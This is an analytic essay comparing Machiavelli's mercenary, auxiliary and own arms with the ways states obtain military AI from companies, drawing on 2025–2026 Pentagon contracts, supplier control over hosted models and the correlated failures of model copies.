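# Machiavelli's mercenary, auxiliary and own arms, applied to military AI

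## Machiavelli's kinds of arms and how armies obtain AI

Niccolò Machiavelli (1469–1527), a Florentine official and political writer, sorted the forces that defend a state into four kinds. A ruler can hire soldiers (mercenaries), borrow them from another ruler (auxiliaries), raise them from his own people (own arms), or combine these (mixed arms). Machiavelli thought a state's survival depended on the choice. Armies have since come to depend on company AI, meaning an AI system that a private company builds and supplies to a state for military work. Company AI has no obvious place in Machiavelli's list. Which of his kinds does it most resemble, if any?

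Whether military AI counts as mercenary, auxiliary or own arms matters to the client state, the state whose forces use the AI, because each kind of force fails differently. A mercenary company has its own interests, which a government can try to manage with money, contract terms and a rival supplier in reserve. An auxiliary army takes its orders from someone else, and the client state cannot change that with money. Perhaps company AI is only equipment, like an aircraft, in which case Machiavelli's warnings about soldiers do not apply to it. Or perhaps an army without citizens cannot be a republic's own, whoever built the machines.

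In September 2026 Emil Michael, the US Department of Defense's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that the Pentagon had made a mistake in being "solely reliant on one model", according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The model was Anthropic's Claude, and Michael's remedy was to buy from several companies at once. That is a sensible remedy for dependence on one supplier, but it does much less for a state whose main problem is that it has no arms of its own, in Machiavelli's sense.

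Nobody seems to have published a detailed comparison of Machiavelli's kinds of arms with the ways armies obtain AI. Anyone who wants one has to piece it together from Machiavelli's text and from what people have said about related questions, such as who controls a model after a government has bought it.

### Machiavelli and Italy's hired soldiers

Machiavelli was second chancellor of the Florentine Republic from 1498 to 1512. He handled much of its correspondence and helped raise troops and the money for them. He also promoted a citizen militia. He lost his office in 1512, when the Medici family returned to power. Soon afterwards he wrote *The Prince*, a short handbook for rulers, and then the *Discourses*, a longer commentary on the Roman historian Livy. Neither book was printed in his lifetime.

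Machiavelli's Italy fought its wars mostly with hired men. Alexander Lee, a biographer of Machiavelli, writes in Engelsberg Ideas' *Machiavelli's take on mercenaries* that by about 1500 states like Florence relied almost entirely on mercenaries. The men came in large bands, each led by a *condottiere*, a captain who served under a contract (the *condotta*). Lee writes that mercenaries had risen over the previous two centuries because wars had grown and new weapons such as the crossbow required specialised training. The contracts were also flexible, so a state could hire as many men as it needed, for anything from a couple of months to a few years, and could add another band in the middle of a campaign.

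Machiavelli's own explanation for why Italian states hired mercenaries, in chapter 12 of *The Prince*, is political. Italy had thrown off the authority of the Holy Roman Emperor and broken up into more states, many of which fell into the hands of the Church or of republics. The Church consisted of priests, and the citizens of the republics were not used to arms, so both "commenced to enlist foreigners".

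AI is a fairly close modern counterpart to Lee's crossbow, because the skill lies outside the state, which must buy it or go without. In his doctoral thesis on defence contract law, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) points out that national security needs and federal money drove the development of other military technologies, whereas commercial firms fund and advance most AI for civilian customers. He concludes that the US military cannot become ready for AI at the speed and scale it wants without those firms.

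### The four kinds and the three marks

Machiavelli uses "mercenaries" to mean soldiers whom a state hires under a captain it appoints by contract. In W. K. Marriott's translation, he tells the ruler that they are "found and paid by you" and that their commander is "a third party, which you have made their head". He thought they had no reason to stay in the field beyond "a trifle of stipend", and that they were useless in war and dangerous in peace.

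Auxiliaries are troops that another ruler lends while keeping command of them. Chapter 13 of *The Prince* first gives the example of Pope Julius II, whose mercenaries had disappointed him in a campaign against Ferrara, so he arranged for King Ferdinand of Spain to send men instead. Machiavelli ranked auxiliaries below mercenaries because auxiliaries arrive united and already obey someone else.

Machiavelli defines auxiliaries exactly in the *Discourses* (book II, chapter 20, *Of the dangers incurred by princes or republics*). In Ninian Hill Thomson's translation, they are troops that another ruler sends, "paid by him and under officers by him appointed". A little further on, Machiavelli adds a flag to the definition, saying that they come "under his own flag, under his own officers, and in his own pay". (Thomson slightly confuses this by later writing of "hired auxiliaries", although by definition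 the lender pays them.) Who pays the troops, who appoints their officers and whose flag they serve under are three convenient marks for classifying them, though Machiavelli didn't list them that way. He cared about authority over the troops, which belongs entirely to the ruler who sent them and not to the one who asked for them.

His main example in that chapter is two legions that Rome left to protect the city of Capua. They were Rome's own soldiers, but to Capua they were auxiliaries. The label therefore describes a force's relation to the state it defends, and one army can carry two labels at once. By the same reasoning, an American company's model might be one kind of arms for the United States and another for an ally.

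Machiavelli defines own arms by who the soldiers are, not by their pay, officers or flag. Own arms are forces "composed either of subjects, citizens, or dependents", and "all others are mercenaries or auxiliaries". Carthage, which he mentions in passing, put its own citizens in command of its hired troops, but the troops were still mercenaries, and they turned on Carthage after its first war with Rome. Pay, officers and flag therefore distinguish auxiliaries from mercenaries well but mercenaries from own arms poorly, since a state can supply all three and still not have arms of its own in his sense.

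Of the three terms, "dependents" is the loosest and the most likely to admit something new. Machiavelli's Italian is *o di sudditi o di cittadini o di creati tua*. A *creato* was a client or member of the household whom a lord had brought up or advanced, and who owed his position to that lord; English once used "creature" in much the same way. Although the word literally means "created", it refers to people whose careers a lord had made. Counting an AI that a state has built for itself among its *creati* would therefore extend Machiavelli's definition, though doing so may be reasonable.

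Mixed arms are partly a state's own and partly mercenary or auxiliary. Machiavelli's example is France, where King Charles VII had set up national cavalry and infantry. His son Louis XI replaced the infantry with hired Swiss foot soldiers, and the French cavalry grew so used to fighting beside the Swiss that it no longer seemed able to win without them. Machiavelli judged a mixed army much better than a purely mercenary or purely auxiliary one, but much worse than one made up entirely of a state's own troops.

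Cesare Borgia, the pope's son who conquered the Romagna, used three of the four kinds of arms in turn. He captured Imola and Forlì with French auxiliaries but decided that he could not rely on them. He then hired the Orsini and Vitelli as mercenaries, found them "doubtful, unfaithful, and dangerous", destroyed them, and finally relied on his own soldiers. Machiavelli noticed that Borgia's reputation rose with each change.

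### What armies use AI for

The best-known military AI system is the Maven Smart System, which the US government owns and the company Palantir developed (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Maven brings together intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps in one place for commanders and analysts. Defense Department officials say that they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, and that it handles about 6 million pages of text a day. Much of its work is more routine. For example, the Marines now file their situation reports through a Maven application instead of by hand.

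Logistics is another large use of military AI. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* summarises an interview by the trade outlet DefenseScoop with the chief data and AI officer of US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo. Specialists on the command's operations floor built about 33 small applications in the first two weeks of the Iran campaign and ran them inside Maven. One picked out State Department cables about basing and overflight. Another summarised the past 24 hours for the commander in about 15 seconds, a job that used to occupy four or five people for hours. About half of the tools are still in use. These claims all come from one official, and nobody has independently checked the time savings.

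GenAI.mil is a portal for office work that the Pentagon intends for more than 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that, since the end of August 2026, users have been able to chat with OpenAI's ChatGPT and Elon Musk's Grok in addition to Google's Gemini. The Pentagon's version of ChatGPT supports unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration, including filling out travel forms. The portal's capabilities are modest so far. One official complained to Vincent in September that he could not use it to build agents (programs that use a model to carry out a chain of steps) or connect it to his inbox, and that he got more done at home with a private subscription to Claude.

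Other systems are more directly involved in the use of weapons. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, covers an attempt to have AI agents propose targets. In drones, some AI helps operators interpret crowded sensor data, and some flies the aircraft. Shephard Media's *Advances in AI sensing technology reshape how UAV operators interpret battlefield data* covers the first kind. Shephard also reports a plan under which Hivemind, Shield AI's autonomy software, could let the Royal Navy's uncrewed Proteus helicopter hunt submarines independently. Demand extends beyond the United States and Britain. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* lists Russia, China and Israel as adopters of AI systems that support military decisions, and mentions reports that Iran used commercial models to find American bases.

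Most of these systems still advise people. The software gives an officer a summary or a proposed target, and the officer decides. When the Pentagon signed its agreements for classified networks in May 2026, officials did not explain in detail how the forces would use the tools, as Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies* noted. Advice can still strongly influence what forces do. According to Homeland Security Newswire, US forces came close to boarding a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe that the ship was taking nuclear components to Iran. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it. An officer who has no time to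 check a target still formally makes the decision, but mostly accepts the software's choice.

### How a company makes a model

The AI in most of the recent contracts is a large language model, a program that answers requests with text or computer code. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers it learns in training, and a large model has many billions of them. The developer starts with roughly random weights and has the model predict the next word in an enormous body of text. An automatic procedure measures the error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats this an immense number of times. Further training then shapes how the model answers, including which requests it refuses.

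Training an AI model produces a file containing the model's weights. Anyone who has the file and enough specialised chips can run the model, copy it and alter it by more training. An ordinary model's weights do not change as people use it, so to update it, the developer must issue a new file or somebody must change the software around the old one.

Since refusals come from training, a client can ask for fewer of them. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, describes a contract document in which the Pentagon sought a custom model with "minimal refusal rates". He obtained the document through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. OpenAI says that it rejected the phrase and that the signed contract does not contain it, and the Pentagon also denies agreeing to it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the executed version,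 then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. Even if OpenAI is right, the draft shows that the Pentagon wanted a model that refused less often.

The software around the weights also matters, and a second company may have written it. An integrator builds other companies' models into a larger system, as Palantir does with Maven. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* quotes a December 2025 White House budget office memo that gives examples of what a vendor may add to a model it did not develop: "classifiers, system prompts, fine-tuning, content moderation and filters". A classifier is a smaller program that screens requests or answers. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request, and fine-tuning is extra training, usually brief, that alters the weights. An officer who gets an unhelpful answer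 may be unable to tell which company is responsible.

A usage policy is a different kind of restraint. It sets the supplier's terms for what customers may do with the model, and it is part of the contract, not the model's weights. Pentagon buying guidance from October 2026 lists such policies among the documents that contractors may have to hand over, along with technical documentation and, for riskier systems, information about training and safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*.

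Usage terms also caused the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic insisted on terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the first time it had done this to an American firm (Noury 2026, *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*). A federal court in California struck down a related government action in August, but an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation on 25 September, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*.

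### Three ways to supply it

Pay is the easiest of Machiavelli's three marks to identify here, because the client state pays. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, for prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) traces the tools now on the military's classified networks back to those prototypes. Who commands these tools is harder to determine, and depends a good deal on where the model weights are stored.

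| Arrangement | Where the weights sit | Who runs the machines | How a new version arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | With the supplier or its partner | The supplier or its partner | The supplier swaps it in |
| Model on a classified network | Inside the state's closed network | The state, or a cloud firm that it has cleared | The supplier or an integrator installs it |
| Weights handed over | With the state | The state | The state obtains a new file or trains the old one further |

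With a hosted model, the user's request goes to the supplier's machines and only the answer comes back, so the supplier can cut off access. American civilian agencies buy Claude this way. Business Today describes an October 2026 agreement that lets them get it directly from Anthropic, through resellers or, increasingly, through the big cloud platforms, and pay by use with no minimum commitment. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil probably uses hosted models too. Its first products came from Google's cloud business, and its models are cleared for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's grade for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data.

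Secret work runs on government networks closed off from the public internet. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to put AI on its Impact Level 6 and 7 networks, and it later added Oracle. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* explains that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle provide the computing environments in which the models run. A single answer in Maven can thus depend on a developer, a cloud firm and an integrator, and changing one of them takes time. About six months after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, Michael said the move of classified systems to other suppliers was about 90% complete, with the Maven work finished some months earlier.

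A state that holds the weights on its own machines is in the strongest position of the three, because no supplier can switch the model off. The simplest way to do this is to use an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to run. Nvidia's agreement with the Pentagon covers its open Nemotron models, which the military can inspect and modify. Reflection, a young company that Nvidia backs, is also working on open models, though it had not released one when it signed.

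Holding the model file does not give a state the engineers or the stock of chips that produced it, and the state will need both if it wants to train a successor of its own. Michael objected to relying on one supplier because "every month this industry changes", and a model that nobody outside the state updates falls behind at the same rate.

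## The case that company AI is a mercenary force

A state that has to go back to a company for every new model is in much the same position as an Italian city renewing a mercenary captain's contract, or *condotta*. When a *condotta* ran out, the two sides could renegotiate, and the captains, who knew what they were worth, usually asked a high price, as Lee notes in Engelsberg Ideas. Company AI looks more like mercenary arms than any of Machiavelli's other categories because the state pays, the company serves under a contract, and either side can eventually walk away.

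The mercenary label only matters, though, if Machiavelli's warnings about mercenaries also apply to company AI. He made several claims about how hired troops behave, and some fit AI better than others.

### Machiavelli's argument in chapter 12

Machiavelli argues that hired soldiers' pay is "not sufficient to make them willing to die for you", so they serve readily while the job is safe and leave when the fighting starts. The elder Sforza, a captain serving Queen Joanna II of Naples, left her unprotected, and she had to turn to the King of Aragon to save her kingdom. Machiavelli also blames hired troops for the ease with which Charles VIII of France overran Italy.

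He then argues that an incompetent captain will lose his employer the war, while an able one will pursue his own greatness, either by oppressing his employer or by attacking people his employer wanted left alone. Milan hired Francesco Sforza, the elder Sforza's son, to fight Venice. He beat the Venetians at Caravaggio in 1448 and then joined them against Milan.

Machiavelli expects the objection that anyone with an army might do this, hired or not. He answers by pointing to institutions rather than character. A republic can recall a citizen it sends to command if he does badly, and "hold him by the laws" if he does well. It cannot control a captain in this way if he can take his men elsewhere.

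The last claim about mercenaries in *The Prince* is that hired captains changed how war was fought. They had no territory and lived on their pay, so they could not feed many men. A few foot soldiers gave a captain no standing, but a moderate force of cavalry did. The captains therefore disparaged infantry, until an army of 20,000 had fewer than 2,000 men on foot. They also made the work safer for themselves by taking prisoners instead of killing, freeing them without ransom, and not attacking towns at night or campaigning in winter. Even if Machiavelli was unfair to the captains, anyone who sells one kind of force has a reason to persuade the buyer that it is the kind that wins wars.

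### What people mean by "digital mercenaries"

Several writers have called technology firms or their staff mercenaries, but they mean different things by the word, and few of them are writing about the developers of large models. Feltham (2026) comes closest in *How tech billionaires became dogs of war*, a newspaper column about OpenAI, Anthropic and Palantir. He complains that military work now brings profits too large for these companies to refuse.

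Defense One's *As warfare becomes engineering, the era of the digital mercenary dawns* (2026) covers a White House policy of August 2026, under which the government will pay private cybersecurity firms to disrupt and destroy foreign adversaries' computer networks. The firms carry out the attacks themselves, under government supervision, so "mercenary" suits them rather well. Raphael Parens and Christopher Faulkner, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, apply the idea to individuals: drone pilots, coders and data analysts who learned their skills in the Ukraine war and may sell them elsewhere afterwards. An older article, Small Wars Journal's *The Advent of the "Digital Mercenaries"*, explicitly makes the comparison with condottieri, but its examples are companies that sell spyware. Naughton (2026), in *Guess who the US military just recruited*, pictures the model itself as the recruit,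 which he calls "Private AI", a pun on the army rank.

McFate (2019), in *Mercenaries and War*, offers a stricter test. A mercenary is an armed civilian who does military operations for pay in a foreign conflict zone. A courier firm that delivers a parcel to Kabul in wartime doesn't qualify, because armies are not the only people who need parcels delivered, whereas a civilian who trains troops there does. By that test the answer depends on the task. A chatbot that fills in travel forms resembles the courier. Software that proposes targets does a job that only armed forces have. Its makers are not armed, however, and most of them are nowhere near the war, so even a targeting contract meets McFate's definition only in part. (In an interview for The Atlantic's *The Return of the Mercenary* (2015), McFate put drones and private armies in the same category, since both let a government fight without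 sending its citizens.)

Machiavelli's own definition is looser. It asks only whether the state hired the force and appointed its head by contract, and company AI passes.

### The company as captain and the model as soldier

A mercenary band had a captain who signed the contract and men who fought. With company AI, the company signs the contract and the model does the work. Distinguishing the company from the model helps because most of what Machiavelli wrote about mercenaries could be true only of the company.

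Machiavelli said that mercenaries desert because their pay is not enough to make them willing to die. A model cannot desert for that reason, because it draws no wages and has no life to lose. If the enemy shoots down a drone with a model on board, the other copies carry on as before. A model may refuse a request, but most refusals go back to something the company decided when training it. Leaving aside whether an AI agent might act on ends of its own, any motive for desertion has to be the company's.

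The company's people seldom risk their lives either, though Defense One mentions engineers from the drone maker Shield AI who work alongside Ukrainian soldiers, sometimes under fire. A developer of language models mostly risks losing customers, staff and investors. Feltham recounts that when OpenAI took on Pentagon work in early 2026, after Anthropic's deal had collapsed, users reportedly uninstalled ChatGPT rapidly, while Claude went to the top of Apple's App Store. Some years earlier, Google had pulled out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone images, after its employees protested. America First Policy Institute's *In Claude We Trust?* points out that Palantir took its place.

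The argument from pay still applies to the company, but the question is now whether it will stay when a war costs it more than the contract brings in. The big AI developers may be harder to keep than the condottieri, who lived on their wages. A developer like xAI has a large civilian business besides its Pentagon contract, with 117 million people using Grok every month by March 2026, according to Matthew Petti's book review in Reason.

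The civilian business also makes these companies less dangerous in peacetime. *Machiavelli on the Mercenary* (Harper's, 2007) reprints a passage from *The Art of War* about soldiers who lost their pay when Italy's wars ended and, knowing no other trade, formed companies and extorted money from the cities. A company that sells chatbots to the public has another trade, but some drone makers no longer do. The venture capitalist Clayton Williams told the journalist Sharon Weinberger that his drone companies were trying to sell to Walmart five years ago and now get 90 percent of their revenue from the military.

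Companies would object that they don't serve only for money. Fang's *Silicon Valley Goes To War* describes an industry that now talks of defending the West. That talk may be sincere, but it doesn't settle whether the companies are mercenaries. McFate has seen American mercenaries turn down work on political grounds, and some will never take money from Russia or China. Citizen soldiers also care about reward. According to a review in Law & Liberty, Lynch, a scholar of Machiavelli's writing on war, argues that the incentives Machiavelli relied on to make good soldiers were mercenary ones.

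The best-known threat by a supplier to withdraw during a war came in March 2025, when Elon Musk wrote that Ukraine's front line would collapse if he turned off Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Musk*. Ukraine has also faced restrictions on its access to Starshield, the military version. Musk insists that Washington was responsible for any disruption, as AFP reported in Gulf News' *Who controls the battlefield as AI transforms modern warfare?*. If he is right, Ukraine's problem is with a foreign government, which would make the satellites closer to auxiliaries than to mercenaries. *Elon Musk Moves Against the Russians in Ukraine* also credits Musk with helping Ukraine regain the momentum at the front.

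The record with AI so far goes against Machiavelli's prediction that hired arms run away. Insider.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη πάει... πόλεμο* reports that Anthropic's relations with the Pentagon broke down only hours before the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026, and that the company's tools still assisted the attack. OpenAI has said that it could end its contract if the government broke the terms, but that it doesn't expect this to happen. One war is a small sample. Still, while a company could plausibly have a motive to withdraw its AI in wartime, there is no clear case of one doing so.

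A mercenary captain who left took his men with him. A company that leaves can likewise withdraw a model it hosts, but a model on the client's own machines, unlike the captain's men, stays behind.

### Able and unable companies

The incompetent captain's obvious counterpart is an AI system that misleads its users. The false alarm over the Chinese ship began with a report that someone at Special Operations Command wrote with a chatbot's help. An official told CNN that the command's AI tools were "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to Reason. This half of the dilemma applies to both the company and the model, since a client suffers whether the product is bad or the supplier installs it badly. But the problem isn't unique to hired arms, because officers wrote mistaken reports long before they had chatbots.

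Machiavelli's warning about able captains is harder to apply to AI companies. Francesco Sforza could turn on Milan because he commanded an army, whereas a company that supplies software to a headquarters commands nobody there. The comparison is closer when the company operates the system itself. In April 2026 US Central Command hired Shield AI to provide surveillance with V-BAT drones that the company owns and operates. SpaceX likewise runs the Starlink satellites that connect American troops. A former senior defence official told Defense One that such arrangements are attractive because the technologies are fragile and "the people that built them are the ones that know how they work". Even so, a surveillance drone would be of little use in seizing a city, and federal law bars contractors from combat.

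Florence hired Paolo Vitelli to take Pisa. Machiavelli argues that if Vitelli had succeeded, the Florentines could not have resisted him if he had joined their enemies, and would have had to obey him if they had kept him. Venice had a similar problem with Carmagnola, who had won battles for it and then seemed to lose interest. The Venetians no longer expected to win under him but were afraid to let him go, so they killed him. A captain could put his employer in this position without turning on it, because he was too useful to lose.

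A state can come to depend on an AI company. The Nation (2026) reported that President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately but gave the Pentagon six months, and that he threatened the company with criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during that time. The threat suggests that the government could not easily do without the company.

An able company can also win money and political access. *Welcome to the Era of the AI-Powered War Machine* (Abou-Elias and Hartung, 2026) points to Palantir, which has an open-ended $1 billion contract with the Department of Homeland Security and whose chief executive, Alex Karp, publicly defends the department's use of its software. Weinberger's *Valley of Death* led a Telegraph reviewer to ask whether the American state now serves Silicon Valley. This is a kind of ambition, though much milder than Sforza's.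 It belongs to the company rather than the model, which does not win contracts or meet ministers.

The United States is also better able than Milan was to use Machiavelli's remedy, arms of its own. Its main suppliers are American companies subject to American law. According to OKO.press, the armed forces swore in people from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir as lieutenant colonels in June 2025. That makes at least those few people officers whom the state can recall. Karp has warned that an industry which takes away office jobs and lets down the military is inviting nationalisation. A foreign client has none of these powers over an American company.

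### Who decides how wars are fought

Machiavelli's complaint about the infantry applies best to company AI, because it requires only that the people who sell a kind of force also have a say in what the state buys. They need not be cowardly or treacherous.

Military suppliers do have a say in which capabilities the Pentagon pursues. On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced Project Meridian, a study of future warfare led by Elon Musk, Palmer Luckey and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich. The panel is to identify the "capabilities we must master". Luckey founded Anduril, which supplies the Pentagon with jammers, interceptors and robotic wingmen for its aircraft. Musk's SpaceX launches the Pentagon's satellites (Demarest 2026, *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study*) and also owns xAI. Hegseth defended the use of outsiders by saying that the Pentagon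 would be biased if it both asked the questions and answered them, according to *Elon Musk to co-lead US effort to study future of warfare* (Hindustan Times). He is right, but suppliers are biased too, just as Florence's hired cavalry captains would have been if the city had asked them how many horsemen it needed.

Investors push in the same direction. Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London reports that American venture capital investment in defence startups doubled between 2019 and 2022. *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* (Schwarz, 2025) examines how this affects military norms. In Asia Times, she argues that the investors need armed forces to adopt the technology industry's taste for speed and scale, and that this makes the investors political as well as financial players.

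This doesn't mean they are giving bad advice. Machiavelli thought the mercenary captains had left Italy with a worse way of fighting, and nobody has shown that AI has done the same. Parens and Faulkner observe that in Ukraine drones, commercial sensors and data-driven targeting have cut the time between finding a target and destroying it from days to hours or even minutes. An army that had watched that war might buy much the same things even if no company promoted them.

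If there is a bias, it probably also runs the opposite way from the one Machiavelli described. His captains slowed war down to spare themselves fatigue and danger. A software company's staff mostly don't fight, and its investors want speed. Such companies would neglect whatever they don't sell, perhaps artillery shells or trained soldiers, as his captains neglected infantry. Meridian's findings are due around the end of January 2027, and it will be worth checking how well they cover those needs.

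## The case that company AI is an auxiliary force

Machiavelli thought mercenaries were bad and auxiliaries, soldiers borrowed from another ruler, were worse. He objected that auxiliaries obeyed somebody other than their host. The same objection applies to company AI, because a company settles most of what its model will and won't do before any army uses it. It applies even though a client state pays for its AI itself, while the ruler who sent Machiavelli's auxiliaries paid them.

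Nobody seems to have called company AI an auxiliary force in Machiavelli's sense. The closest work is *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026), which warns of "supplier boundary control", the risk that a vendor's policies, updates or withdrawal of service will change what a sovereign military can decide in practice. This risk is about command, so paying the vendor on time does not remove it.

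### Why Machiavelli feared auxiliaries more than mercenaries

Machiavelli writes in *The Prince* that auxiliaries are "all united" and "all yield obedience to others", so they can turn on their host as soon as the war ends. Mercenaries need more time because they don't all come from one community, and their employer pays them and chose their commander, who "is not able all at once to assume enough authority to injure you". An employer who sees his captain growing too strong may still be able to stop the man's pay or replace him, while the host of a borrowed army can only complain to the king who sent it.

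Machiavelli probably exaggerated how loosely mercenary armies held together, since a condottiere brought men who already followed him. A ruler who relies on auxiliaries is still in a worse position than one who hires mercenaries, because he had no part in choosing their commander and has no contract with him.

Machiavelli writes that "in mercenaries dastardy is most dangerous; in auxiliaries, valour" (dastardy means cowardice). Hired troops are dangerous because they may not fight. Borrowed troops may fight very well, but then the strongest army in the host's territory takes its orders from abroad. A ruler who borrows an army is therefore ruined if it loses and its captive if it wins. Machiavelli claims that a wise prince would rather lose with his own men than win with someone else's.

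Valour corresponds fairly naturally to the quality of an AI model. When a model is poor, staff officers notice its mistakes and go back to doing the work themselves. When it is excellent, they check it less, the people who knew the old methods leave, and commanders make plans that only work with the model. Each success strengthens whoever controls the next version. If company AI is an auxiliary, a client state should worry more as the product improves, though buyers don't usually think about quality this way.

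The *Discourses* chapter *Of the dangers incurred by princes or republics* gives two reasons a victorious auxiliary army plunders its host. Either the ruler who sent it orders the plunder, or the soldiers have "ambitious ends of their own". Rome's legions in Capua, for example, plotted to seize the city even though Rome did not want to break its treaty with it. The case that company AI is an auxiliary force requires only the first danger, harm on the sender's orders, so it doesn't depend on a model having ambitions.

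Machiavelli also limits his warning in that chapter. He tells states to try anything else before calling in auxiliaries "when they have to rest their entire hopes of safety on them". The warning would cover a navy that could no longer find submarines without a foreign company's model, but not one that only lets the company's chatbot draft its travel orders.

The philosopher Sean Erwin distinguishes mercenaries from auxiliaries, which readers of Machiavelli often treat as a single problem, the arms of others. *Machiavelli and the Problems of Military Force* (Erwin, 2022) gives mercenary, auxiliary and mixed forces a chapter each. An earlier article on auxiliaries alone, *The Metabolism of the State* (Erwin, 2015), argues that Machiavelli's view of them is more nuanced than it looks, because he describes them both as an instrument for projecting power, from the standpoint of a prince who employs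 them, and as a force that exposes the state's projects to chance, from the standpoint of the people.

Erwin's two standpoints apply well to AI, although he is not writing about it. A government whose companies supply AI to other countries' armies gains a means of exerting power abroad, whether or not it intended to. For citizens of a country that buys the AI, part of their defence depends on the decisions of a foreign government they cannot vote for.

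### Pay, officers and flag

Of the three marks of auxiliary troops, pay applies to software directly, but the officer and the flag need some translation. An officer decides what the troops will do, so the nearest equivalent is control over the model's training, updates and terms of use. A flag shows which ruler a force belongs to, and the best substitute is probably the supplier's home state, whose laws the supplier must obey.

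| Arrangement | Who pays | Who holds the officers' authority | Whose flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The client state | The supplier, which trains and updates the model, sets the usage policy and can end access | The supplier's home state |
| Model on a classified network | The client state | Divided: the supplier trains the model and sets the usage policy, while the client controls the network and perhaps the timing of updates | The supplier's home state, though it has less direct means of interfering |
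| Weights handed over | The client state, or nobody if the weights are free to download | The client state, once the original training is over | In practice, the client state |

A hosted model has two of the three marks of an auxiliary, and pay is the exception.

Even who pays is less clear than it looks in the table. The client pays to use the model, but Bowne notes that commercial firms paid for most of its development. The client is a little like a ruler who pays the wages of a borrowed army for one campaign, after another king has recruited and trained it.

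If Capua had repaid Rome every coin it spent on the two legions, they would still have taken their orders from Rome, and Capua would have been in the same danger. If Rome had instead kept paying the legions but placed them wholly and permanently under Capua's magistrates, Capua would have received something more like a subsidy. The danger therefore depends mostly on whose officers command the troops, and little on who pays them. Machiavelli gives the same reason for calling auxiliaries the most harmful troops, which is that the host "has no authority over them".

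A supplier may not have an officer's authority, however. The client state chose the company, just as Florence chose its captains, and the client's own staff make the daily requests. The supplier's remaining power is mostly a veto. It can forbid certain uses through a usage policy or end all of them by cutting off access, but it can't use either to make the model do anything. The Roman senate could order a legion to march, whereas a company can't command a model that sits on a closed military network.

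The best answer to this objection is that updates can change how a model behaves. If a new version is more cautious than the old one, or ranks possible targets differently, the officers who use it have in effect been given a new commander, perhaps without any say in the choice. According to *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, guidance for public bodies that buy AI increasingly stresses control over versions, the right to return to an earlier version, vendor documentation, and testing before deployment. A client that gets all of these has regained much of its officers' authority, even if it never sees the weights.

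A client that holds a model's weights has taken back nearly all control of it, since the client can alter even the choices the developer made in training. The Pentagon already runs dozens of open-weight models, according to Schneier on Security's *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*. Calling those models auxiliaries would stretch the word too far. The auxiliary case is strongest for hosted models and weakens as the client gains control of the machines and updates.

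### A hundred soldiers and a hundred copies

Machiavelli feared auxiliaries partly because they were united, and copies of one model are more united than any legion. An invented example shows why this matters. In a force of 100 soldiers, each has a 1 per cent chance of refusing a certain kind of order, and each decides independently. In a force of 100 copies of one model, all refuse together 1 per cent of the time and all obey the other 99 per cent.

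| Invented example | 100 independent soldiers | 100 copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number refusing | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that none refuse | About 37 per cent | 99 per cent |
| Chance that ten or more refuse | About 1 in 13 million | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that all refuse | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1 in 100 |

The chance that no soldier refuses is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 0.37, so on most occasions at least one does. With the copies, the commander usually has his whole force, which is Machiavelli's auxiliary army at its best, "useful and good" in itself. But on one occasion in a hundred all the copies refuse, which for practical purposes never happens with the soldiers. The average number of refusals is one in both cases, so a test that reported only the average would not show this difference.

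The example oversimplifies both soldiers and AI models. Soldiers talk to each other, so one soldier's refusal can spread and become a mutiny. Copies of a model receive different requests, and their answers usually involve some randomness, so a few may refuse while others comply. Still, when a supplier changes its usage policy or ends access, that affects every copy it hosts at once.

Copies of a model are also united in their mistakes. If an update makes the model slightly too likely to identify a lorry as a missile launcher, every headquarters that installs the update will have the same bias. A hundred analysts would make plenty of errors too, but they wouldn't all make the same one at the same time, and some would probably catch the others' mistakes.

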